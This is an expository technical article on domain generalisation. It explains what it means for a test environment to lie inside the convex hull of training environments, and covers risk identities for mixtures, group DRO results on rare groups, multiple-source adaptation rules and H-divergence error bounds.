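# Generalisation to test environments inside and outside the convex hull of the training environments

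## What does it mean for a test environment to lie inside the hull of the training environments?

The standard theory of how well a machine-learning model will do on new examples assumes that they come from the same source as the training examples. Often they don't, as when a speech recogniser is used with new speakers, or a medical classifier is used in a hospital with different patients and scanners. Domain generalisation is the study of this problem when the training data come from several sources and the model has to work on a new source from which no data are available yet. Researchers commonly expect such a model to do well if the new source lies somewhere between the training sources, and badly if it lies beyond them. They use the convex hull, a concept from geometry, to make "between" exact. But one can take the hull of several different things, and the same test data can lie inside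 one hull and outside another.

### Environments, risk and the unseen environment

An *environment* (many papers say *domain*) is a source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. Write $P_e$ for the distribution of environment $e$, and $(x, y)$ for one example, say a photograph and the word "cat". A model $f$ turns inputs into predictions, and a loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction against the correct label. The model's *risk* on the environment is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

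$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

We can't compute this exactly because we don't have the whole distribution, but we can compute the average loss on a finite sample. The simplest way to train is to pool the samples from all the training environments and minimise their average loss, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). ERM ignores which environment each example came from, but Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) note in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* that it is often a strong baseline.

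Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes between environments, but the correct label for each input stays the same. For instance, one hospital may treat more old people than another, while a given scan calls for the same diagnosis in both. The link between input and label can also change. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) call this *concept shift* and point out that many methods assume it doesn't occur, although real data can easily violate that assumption.

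The learner gets data from the training environments and nothing from the test environment, not even unlabelled inputs. Without further assumptions the task is hopeless, because, as Albuquerque and colleagues observe, one can always construct a distribution on which a given model has high risk. Some assumption has to relate the test environment to the training ones, and a popular choice is that the test environment lies in their convex hull.

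### Convex combinations and convex hulls

A *convex combination* of points is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to one. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ give the point (1, 1). The *convex hull* is the set of all convex combinations, which here is the filled triangle with those three points as corners. For a larger scatter of points in the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The point (3, 3) lies outside the triangle, so writing it as a weighted sum of the corners, with weights that add up to one, requires a negative weight of −½ on (0, 0). Sums that allow negative weights but still have weights adding up to one are called *affine combinations*, and they can reach points outside the hull.

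The definition also applies outside the plane, to anything we can multiply by a number and add up, including probability distributions, angles, friction coefficients, and images stored as long lists of pixel values.

### The mixture hull

In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell birds from cats in small photographs. One training environment contained upright photographs, and the other contained photographs rotated by 60 degrees. They then tested the networks on photographs rotated by fixed angles from 30 to 150 degrees. Does the 30-degree environment lie in the hull of the training environments?

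Their own definition, which they share with much of the theory of domain generalisation, averages distributions. The *mixture hull* of training environments $e_1, \dots, e_m$ is the set of all distributions

$$P_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i P_{e_i}, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i = 1.$$

To draw an example from $P_\lambda$, we pick a training environment at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then draw an example from it. Apart from the occasional one taken with a tilted camera, every photograph drawn this way is either upright or rotated by 60 degrees. With equal weights the average angle is 30 degrees, but almost none of the photographs are rotated by 30 degrees. No choice of weights changes this, so the test environment lies outside the mixture hull. Zhang and colleagues count an environment as outside only if it is far enough from every mixture.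 Their definition still concerns mixtures of distributions, whereas their experiment varies an angle.

Hospitals are a better example of the mixture hull. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients are younger at hospital A and 30 per cent at hospital B, and the rest are older. A hospital C with 50 per cent younger patients is then a mixture with a weight of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. This holds only if younger patients have the same distribution of scans and diagnoses at all three hospitals, and older patients do too. If C uses a different scanner, no mixture of A and B matches its scans, so C lies outside the hull. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, equate the mixture hull with this kind of change, usually called subpopulation shift, in which only the proportions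 of fixed groups vary.

Whether a test environment lies inside the mixture hull depends on how somebody chose to divide the training data into environments. A hospital D where 90 per cent of patients are younger lies outside the hull of A and B, since producing it would take weights of 1.2 and −0.2. But grouping the same training records by age instead of by hospital, with younger patients in one environment and older patients in another, puts D inside the hull, along with every other mix of younger and older patients.

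Definitions of the hull also differ in which distributions they mix. Albuquerque and colleagues mix distributions over inputs alone and attach a labelling rule to each environment separately, while Rosenfeld and colleagues mix joint distributions of inputs and labels. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) starts from the input-only definition and extends the analysis to joint distributions to cover shifts in the labels too. The difference would matter at the hospitals if the same scan meant disease more often in an older patient than in a younger one. The best prediction for that scan would then change with the mix of ages, and a hull of inputs alone would not capture that change.

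### The factor hull

The *factor hull* is the convex hull of the values that describe the training environments. If the training photographs are at 0 and 60 degrees, it is the interval from 0 to 60, so photographs at 30 degrees lie at its midpoint and those at 150 degrees lie outside it. This is presumably the sense people have in mind when they say that 30 degrees is between 0 and 60. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that interpolation has no single agreed meaning, and mention this version in a footnote as the natural one for anybody who has a model of how the data arise.

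The idea of a convex hull applies naturally to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, often in a simulator whose settings researchers can vary. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with two settings, friction and gravity. During training, either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.2 requires extrapolation. A test with friction and gravity both at 0.5 is harder to classify, because training covered each value but never the two together.

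Kirk and colleagues call such an *unseen combination* "combinatorial interpolation" and place it inside the convex hull of the training settings, but in their own example only some unseen combinations lie inside the hull. The hull is a triangle that contains friction 0.9 with gravity 0.9, for instance, but not 0.5 with 0.5. Friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 in every training setting, and so in any weighted average of training settings, while 0.5 and 0.5 add up to only 1.

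The factor hull has further quirks:

- It needs factors with an order. For game modes or colour schemes, as Kirk and colleagues note, the hull contains just the values that occurred in training.
- With a single training environment it shrinks to a point. *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators* (2025) shows a neural simulator, trained on collapsing heaps of grains with an internal friction angle of 30 degrees, going astray at 20 degrees and at 40. Both values lie outside.
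- Once there are two factors it can depend on the scale. A mere change of units makes no difference, but a switch to logarithms can: friction of 0.7 with gravity of 0.75 lies outside the triangle above, yet inside the hull if one takes the logarithm of every value first.
- It leaves out whatever nobody wrote down as a factor, such as the new scanner at hospital C.

### The point hull

One can also take the hull of the individual training examples instead of the environments. The photographs that Zhang and colleagues rotated come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in which each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, and so a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The *point hull* contains every weighted, pixel-by-pixel average of the training pictures. Averaging an upright bird with the same bird at 60 degrees gives two faint, overlapping birds, which look nothing like one bird at 30 degrees. The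 hull of these two pictures is the straight line between their points. Rotating the photograph from 0 to 60 degrees moves its point along a curve that bends away from that line.

Other training pictures hardly ever fill the gap, though in principle they could. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) tested whether new images lie in the hull by looking for a flat boundary between each image and the entire training set. Such a boundary exists exactly when the image lies outside the hull. All the test images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lay outside, even though they came from the same source as the training images. So the point hull almost certainly excludes the 30-degree photographs, but it also excludes the upright ones on which the network ought to do best.

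This result is part of a wider debate about high-dimensional data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that above roughly 100 dimensions a new example practically never lies in the point hull, so membership is no guide to performance. They rely on a theorem about points spread uniformly through a $d$-dimensional ball. For large $d$, a new point is likely to fall in the hull of $N$ earlier ones only if $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$, or about 11 trillion when $d = 100$.

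*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) makes the natural reply that images have many pixels but often lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions, the intrinsic manifold. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this. They simulated data along a one-dimensional path that bends through many dimensions, and the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest *flat* space that holds the data. The turned photographs suggest that the two sides are talking about different things. Measured along the curve, 30 degrees lies between 0 and 60, but measuring along the curve in effect means using the factor hull.

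A neural network supplies another set of coordinates. Its layers turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, the image's *learned features*, and these lists have a point hull too. Where the 30-degree photographs fall depends on the network. If its features ignore orientation, a picture has the same features at all three angles. If they change along a straight line as the picture turns, the 30-degree version lies between the other two. A network may do neither. Even ordinary test images fall outside the hull as more features are included. Balestriero and colleagues tested random subsets of the 512 features of ResNet-18, a common image network, after training it on the large ImageNet collection. With 10 features, 92 per cent of the CIFAR test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 features 21 per cent did, and with 30 none did.

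The meaning of "hull" can change within a single paper. Krueger and colleagues define extrapolation by the hull of the training examples and remark that the same geometric considerations apply to new domains, but the method they then propose works with weighted combinations of whole distributions.

### The statistician's warning

The expectation that predictions go wrong outside the hull comes from statisticians' long-standing advice not to predict beyond the range of the data. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, give the example of a linear model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income. The same model implies that 50 more years add $50,000, and nothing in the formula shows at what point the number of added years becomes unrealistic.

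King and Zeng also prove why predictions far from the data are risky. If two models agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$, their predictions at distance $r$ from the centre can differ by up to $(L_1 + L_2)\,r$, and we can't tell from the data which is right. The proof is about distance, and they introduce the hull afterwards as a simpler yes-or-no test. They acknowledge that the test can mislead, because a point in the middle of the hull may still be far from any data.

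Their hull is also a point hull, but it has only a handful of variables for each country and year, so real questions fall both inside and outside it. Asking what would have happened if Poland had been an autocracy in 1990 is interpolation, while asking the same about Canada in 1996 is extrapolation. Of 5,814 such switches between autocracy and full democracy, 28.4 per cent lay inside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) applies the same idea to learned models, illustrating the hull as a polygon in the plane and expecting interpolation inside it, but concedes that the test becomes useless once the data have more dimensions than examples.

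Researchers in domain generalisation adopted this expectation along with the word. Rosenfeld and colleagues report a common belief that ERM can interpolate but not extrapolate, and object that it is too vague to assess. Once a hull is chosen, the belief can be split into two precise questions. The first is whether lying inside the hull guarantees low error. Answering it requires a proof, and the mixture hull is the obvious place to look for one, because the risk on an exact mixture is the average of the training risks with the same weights. The second is whether lying inside the hull at least predicts lower error than lying outside. Answering this requires experiments, and the answer could be yes even where no guarantee applies. For example, no theorem about exact mixtures covers the photographs turned by 30 degrees, but a network trained at 0 and 60 degrees may still do better on them than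 on photographs turned by 150 degrees.

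## What is guaranteed when the test environment is an exact mixture of the training ones?

For the mixture hull, the guarantee follows from one line of algebra. If we write expectations as sums (integrals work the same way), the risk of a model $f$ on the mixture $P_\lambda$ is

$$R_\lambda(f) = \sum_{x,y} \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i P_{e_i}(x,y)\Big)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_i \lambda_i \sum_{x,y} P_{e_i}(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_i \lambda_i R_{e_i}(f).$$

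The first step inserts the definition of a mixture, and the second swaps the order of the sums. So the risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the training risks, with the same weights. This holds for any model and any loss function.

Suppose a model has a risk of 0.05 at hospital A and 0.20 at hospital B, and hospital C is a mixture with weight 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. The risk at C is then 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.1625. For any mixture of A and B, the risk lies between 0.05 and 0.20.

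The formula mixes joint distributions, so C has to match the mixture in both its scans and its labels. If C's doctors have adopted a new definition of the disease, the model's risk there can be anything. Under covariate shift, only the inputs need to match. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) considers a different set of test environments, where only the rules linking inputs to labels are mixed. When the inputs also differ between environments, the safest model for that set is typically not the safest for mixtures of joint distributions.

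### Guarding against every mixture

We usually don't know the mixture weights in advance. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example, with patients grouped by which tests they have had. The size of each group in the training data reflects how often doctors ordered that combination of tests, and this may change with clinical practice.

A cautious learner could pick the model that does best on its own worst mixture. That sounds like a search over infinitely many distributions, but a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The worst mixture for a given model therefore puts all its weight on the training environment where the model's risk is highest:

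$$\min_f \max_{\lambda} R_\lambda(f) = \min_f \max_i R_{e_i}(f).$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe this as a game in which a learner picks a model and an adversary then picks the test environment. Letting the adversary choose from the whole hull instead of just the training environments makes no difference, because one of the corners is always a best reply. They conclude that this kind of interpolation adds nothing to the task of doing well on the training environments themselves. (They show that the adversary also plays a corner when the weights may be slightly negative.)

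ERM instead minimises the risk on one mixture, the one with the proportions of the training data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) studied this in *Agnostic Federated Learning* for models trained on data from many phones, where a phone's share of the data can depend on how often it is online or charging. They give a small example in which ERM falls short however much data it has. Two environments contain the same single input. Its label is always 1 in the first environment, and 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The model outputs a probability for label 1, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

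With equal amounts of data from both environments, three quarters of the labels are 1, so ERM outputs ¾. Its risk is 0.29 in the first environment and 0.84 in the second. An output of ½ has a risk of 0.69 in both, which is the lowest possible worst-case risk. On an even mixture of the two environments, however, ERM's risk is only 0.56, while the risk of outputting ½ is still 0.69, so ERM is better for anyone who expects the test proportions to resemble the training ones.

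In the example, the labels in the second environment are coin flips, so no model can get its risk there below 0.69, and the lowest upper bound we can give for all mixtures is also 0.69. One hard or noisy training environment is enough to make the guarantee useless in practice, even if most mixtures are easy.

### Perfect training accuracy and a rare group

All of this concerns risk, not the loss on the training sample, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how different the two can be. They took three tasks in which some irrelevant attribute usually goes along with the correct label, and made a group for each pair of label and attribute:

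- Waterbirds consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, mostly the matching ones. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show a water bird on land.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the hair is blond. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. Only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs have such a word in a second sentence that does follow.

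If we treat each group as a training environment, a test set containing only water birds on land is a corner of the mixture hull, so it lies inside. Sagawa and colleagues took large networks already trained on large general datasets and fine-tuned them on each task. With ERM, the networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training examples correctly in every group. On new examples from Waterbirds, they were right 97.3 per cent of the time on average, but only 60 per cent of the time in the worst group.

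This is consistent with the identity. The risk in that group was always high, but the training accuracy didn't show it. The average test accuracy barely showed it either, because a group that makes up 1.2 per cent of the data and has a 40 per cent error rate adds only about half a percentage point to the average error.

Worst-group training, usually called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), tries to reduce the loss at the worst corner of the hull, which is the training group with the highest loss. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of high-loss groups after each step, and updates the network on the weighted loss. But once a network fits every training example, no group has a high training loss, so reweighting no longer helps. With default settings, group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI, though it gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

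The larger gains came when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting everything, either with a strong penalty on large network weights or by stopping the training early. Some training errors were then unavoidable. ERM let them fall on the rare groups, while group DRO spread them more evenly. These are the accuracies on new examples from the worst group, in per cent:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
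|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, default settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, default settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | no benefit |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | no benefit |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was less than three points below ERM's. Small groups still generalised worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. This raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent.

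Much simpler methods come close to group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded examples until all groups were the same size, then used ERM. Averaged over four tasks, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.8 per cent, against 80.5 for group DRO and 73.5 for plain ERM. The exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0 and the next best method 69.6. Their plain ERM reached 85.5 per cent on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues had reached only 63.7 after their own hyperparameter search, so part of the original gap between ERM and group DRO probably came from tuning. Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. When the validation data lacked them, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

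It is also less clear now that large networks cause high worst-group error. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a small model that made some training errors on Waterbirds had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, while larger models that made none had at least 42.4 per cent. But *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that, with ERM, larger models never did worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained ones often did better.

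LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally helped the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. When they balanced the classes by showing the network examples of the rare class more often, worst-group accuracy on two of the tasks collapsed over a long training run. They believe the network overfitted the few examples they kept repeating.

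Group DRO can still make a large difference. In an income-prediction task in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), worst-group accuracy was 8 per cent with ERM, 56 per cent with group DRO, and 61 per cent with a variant that also allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group. But much depends on how the data are grouped. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) shows that some groupings raise worst-group accuracy and others lower it below the baseline. This is unsurprising, because group DRO guards only against mixtures of the chosen groups. If every group contained the same share of water birds on land, every mixture would too, and guarding against all mixtures would do nothing for those birds in particular.

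### When one environment is rarely sampled

How much does a low risk on the pooled training distribution tell us about other mixtures? Let $p_k$ be the share of environment $k$ in the pool. For every example,

$$P_\lambda(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{p_k}\, p_k P_{e_k}(x,y) \;\le\; \Big(\max_k \frac{\lambda_k}{p_k}\Big)\, P_{\text{pool}}(x,y),$$

so no example is more than $\max_k \lambda_k/p_k$ times as likely in the mixture as in the pool. As long as losses are never negative, the risk on the mixture is at most that many times the pooled risk. This is a special case of a lemma that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove for any two distributions. Outside the hull the ratio may be infinite, because test inputs may never occur in training at all.

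When the test environment is a mixture of the training environments, its risk is at most the pooled training risk divided by the smallest environment's share of the training data. With two environments of equal size, a pooled risk of 0.03 therefore guarantees a risk of at most 0.06 on every mixture. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is water birds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images, so the pooled risk is multiplied by about 86. The average error was 2.7 per cent, which puts the bound above 100 per cent, so the low average guaranteed nothing about the error on water birds on land.

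The pooled risk is itself unknown, so we also need a guarantee that starts from a finite sample. Let $\hat R_\lambda(f)$ be the estimate of the mixture risk that we get by weighting the average losses on the separate samples. For one fixed model and fixed weights, losses between 0 and $M$, and $m_k$ fresh examples from environment $k$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_\lambda(f) \le \hat R_\lambda(f) + M\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

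Mohri and colleagues prove a version of the bound that holds for all models in a class and all mixtures at once. It adds a term for how flexible the class is and a small term for the range of mixture weights. For networks that can fit almost any set of labels, the flexibility term is usually so large that the bound doesn't rule out any error rate, which is consistent with the Waterbirds results.

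The sum under the root is large when the test mixture gives a lot of weight to an environment with few training examples. If $m$ is the total number of examples, the sum equals $s/m$, where $s = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(\lambda_k/p_k)$ is an average of the earlier density ratios. Mohri and colleagues call $s$ the skewness. The effective sample size is therefore $m/s$. It equals $m$ if the test mixture has the training proportions, since $s$ is then 1, and $m_k$, the number of examples from environment $k$, if the test mixture consists entirely of that environment. With losses between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.018 for 4,795 examples and 0.16 for 56.

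A guarantee for all mixtures is limited by the training environment with the smallest sample. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that this makes the bound loose for phones, which typically have only a few hundred examples each. Mohri and colleagues suggest merging phones into clusters, and they add a penalty to the training objective that favours mixtures close to the training proportions. Both remedies give up some protection, because merging shrinks the convex hull and the penalty gives extreme mixtures less weight.

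The problem is milder if the learner can choose which environments to collect data from. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, proved that doing well on the worst of several distributions then takes hardly more examples than learning a single one, provided the model class as a whole has limited complexity. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) constructs a case where the class is simple on each of $k$ environments but not on their mixtures, and the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to $k$.

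Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when the rare groups are tiny. In most of their data sets, each rare group had 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. In one task, the network has to judge whether a small square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background indicates the correct answer in 98 per cent of the training images. The network classified every training image correctly, but only 1.8 per cent of the test images in the worst group.

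Group DRO raised this to 50.3 per cent, but lowered it from 7.3 to 4.8 per cent on a task with smiling faces and a misleading watermark. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, so these results may understate how well it works when used from the start of training. They also point out that choosing between models becomes unreliable, because with two validation images the accuracy in a rare group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which did best most often, generates altered images that in effect add examples to the rare groups. It reached 88.3 per cent on the squares.

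### Combining one predictor per environment

Sometimes we can't pool the data. Hospitals, for example, may be unable to share patient records but willing to share the predictors they trained on them. Suppose the predictor $h_k$ from environment $k$ has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ in that environment. We don't know its risk in the other environments, so we can't bound its risk on a mixture by averaging. In *multiple-source adaptation*, the question is whether we can combine the predictors into one that does well on every mixture.

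A fixed-weight average of the training environments' predictors can fail badly on a mixture of those environments. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, give a counterexample with only two possible inputs, $a$ and $b$. The first environment always produces $a$ with label 0, and its predictor outputs 0 for everything. The second always produces $b$ with label 1, and its predictor outputs 1 for everything. Each predictor has zero error in its own environment. An average with weight $w$ on the second predictor outputs $w$ for both inputs, so its expected squared error on an even mixture is $\tfrac12 w^2 + \tfrac12 (1-w)^2$, which is at least ¼ for every $w$.

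The weights have to depend on the input. Mansour and colleagues weight each predictor by how likely its environment is to have produced the input in question:

$$h_z(x) = \sum_k \frac{z_k P_{e_k}(x)}{\sum_j z_j P_{e_j}(x)}\, h_k(x).$$

Here $z$ is a fixed set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The fraction is the probability that $x$ came from environment $k$ if we pick the environment at random with probabilities $z$. In the counterexample, $a$ never occurs in the second environment, so the first predictor gets all the weight and the output for $a$ is correctly 0. The output for $b$ is correctly 1. The combination is therefore correct on every mixture, for any $z$ with both weights positive.

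If we know the test mixture's weights $\lambda$, we can set $z = \lambda$, and the proof is short. It assumes that each input has the same correct label $y(x)$ everywhere and that the loss is convex, so that the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the losses:

$$R_\lambda(h_\lambda) \le \sum_x P_\lambda(x) \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k P_{e_k}(x)}{P_\lambda(x)}\,\ell(h_k(x), y(x)) = \sum_k \lambda_k R_{e_k}(h_k) \le \varepsilon.$$

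Surprisingly, a single choice of $z$ works for all mixtures, even when we don't know $\lambda$. If we smooth the rule slightly, a fixed-point theorem ensures that for some $z$, the risk of $h_z$ on each training environment exceeds the $z$-weighted average of these risks by at most a tiny amount. That average is the risk of $h_z$ on the mixture with weights $z$, which is at most about $\varepsilon$ by the short proof. So the risk on each training environment is at most about $\varepsilon$, and by the identity at the start of the section, so is the risk on every mixture.

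In *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) later relaxed the assumption about labels by allowing the same input to have different labels in different environments. Their guarantee weakens as the labelling rules diverge. For predictors that output a probability for each label, their 2018 paper restores a risk of about $\varepsilon$ on every mixture by weighting with the joint probability of input and label, but the combined scores for an input may no longer add up to one.

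The rule requires a good $z$ and an estimate of how likely each input is in each environment. Hoffman and colleagues gave the first algorithm for finding $z$, and estimated the input probabilities for images from a network's learned features. They tested the rule on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, using 200 labelled images from each to set $z$. Its accuracy, averaged over the three collections and all their combinations, was 94.7 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent for an equal average of the predictors and 94.6 per cent for a network trained on all the data together.

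Those test sets were all exact mixtures or single training environments, and the results follow the identity closely. The rule classified 91.4 per cent of the 26,032 house-number test images correctly and 95.6 per cent of the 2,007 USPS postal images. The average of these accuracies, weighted by number of images, is 91.7 per cent, which is what Hoffman and colleagues measured on the combined set.

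## What do the error bounds say about distance from the hull?

Few real test environments are exact mixtures of the training environments. A hospital whose patients differ slightly from every mixture of A and B is outside the mixture hull, so the averaging of risks from the last section no longer applies. We still expect a model's risk there to be close to its risk on the nearest mixture, but to turn this into a bound, we need to measure how far apart two environments are. In this section, "hull" means the mixture hull unless we name another.

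### Measuring the distance between two environments

The usual measure is the *H-divergence*, which depends on how well classifiers can tell two environments apart. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of classifiers that output 0 or 1 for every input. The H-divergence between the input distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \big|P(h(x)=1) - Q(h(x)=1)\big|,$$

which ranges from 0 to 2. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 for the scans of younger patients does so 80 per cent of the time at hospital A and 30 per cent at hospital B. The hospitals differ in nothing else, so if the class contains this classifier, the divergence is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.

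The divergence between two environments depends heavily on the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the classifiers that always output 0 or always output 1, every pair of environments has a divergence of 0. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible classifier, the divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

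We can estimate the divergence without any labels by training a classifier to predict which environment an input came from. If the best classifier misclassifies a fraction $e$ of a balanced sample, the divergence is $2(1-2e)$. At the hospitals, the best classifier predicts A for younger patients and B for older ones. It is wrong a quarter of the time, so the divergence is again 1.

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues used this distance to bound the risk in a test environment $T$ by the risk in a single training environment $S$. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, state the bound as

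$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big(R_S(h') + R_T(h')\big).$$

Risk here is the probability of a wrong label. For every pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, the class $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ contains a detector that outputs 1 on the inputs where the two disagree. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest total risk, and let $\lambda$ be that risk.

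1. In the test environment, $h$ can only be wrong where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_T(h) \le R_T(h^*) + P_T(h \ne h^*)$.
2. The probability of disagreement differs between the environments by at most half the divergence, so $P_T(h\ne h^*) \le P_S(h\ne h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)$.
3. In the training environment, the two can only disagree where one of them is wrong, so $P_S(h\ne h^*) \le R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$.

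The bound is the sum of these terms. We can measure the training risk and, given unlabelled test inputs, the divergence, but measuring $\lambda$ requires test labels. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both environments, and the bound is large even when the divergence is small.

### Extending the bound to a hull

Albuquerque and colleagues extended this approach to several training environments and an unseen test environment. They start with a lemma that any two mixtures in the hull of the training environments have a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest divergence between any two training environments.

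To see why, take two mixtures with weights $\pi_k$ and $\pi'_l$, and let $A$ be the set of inputs for which some classifier outputs 1. Because each set of weights adds up to one, we can write the difference between the mixtures as an average over pairs of training environments:

$$\sum_k \pi_k P_k(A) - \sum_l \pi'_l P_l(A) = \sum_{k,l} \pi_k\pi'_l\,\big(P_k(A) - P_l(A)\big).$$

None of the differences on the right exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ in size, so their average doesn't either. Similarly, no two points in a polygon are further apart than its two most distant corners. The argument holds only if the weights are non-negative. Hospital D, where 90 per cent of patients are younger, has weights of 1.2 on A and −0.2 on B. Its divergence from B is 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.2, which is more than the divergence of 1 between A and B.

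The next step is to project the test environment onto the hull, which means finding the mixture with the smallest divergence from it. Write $\pi_i$ for the weights of this nearest mixture and $\delta$ for its divergence from the test environment. For hospital D, the nearest mixture is A by itself, and $\delta$ is 2 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2. The bound for a test environment $U$ is then

$$R_U(h) \le \sum_i \pi_i R_i(h) + \delta + \varepsilon + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\bar U}|f_\pi - f_U|,\; \mathbb{E}_{U}|f_\pi - f_U|\big\}.$$

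It has four terms:

- the average of the training risks, with the weights of the nearest mixture;
- the distance $\delta$ from the test environment to the hull;
- the distance $\varepsilon$ between the two most different training environments;
- the disagreement about labels, where $f_U$ is the labelling rule of the test environment, $f_\pi = \sum_i \pi_i f_i$ averages the training rules, and $\bar U$ is the nearest mixture.

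Strictly speaking, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are defined using a class of detectors that output 1 where two classifiers differ by more than some threshold. This class is a version of $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ for classifiers that output probabilities. Under covariate shift all the labelling rules are the same, so the disagreement between them is zero. If the test environment also lies in the hull, $\delta$ is zero too, and the bound from Albuquerque and colleagues reduces to the average training risk plus $\varepsilon$.

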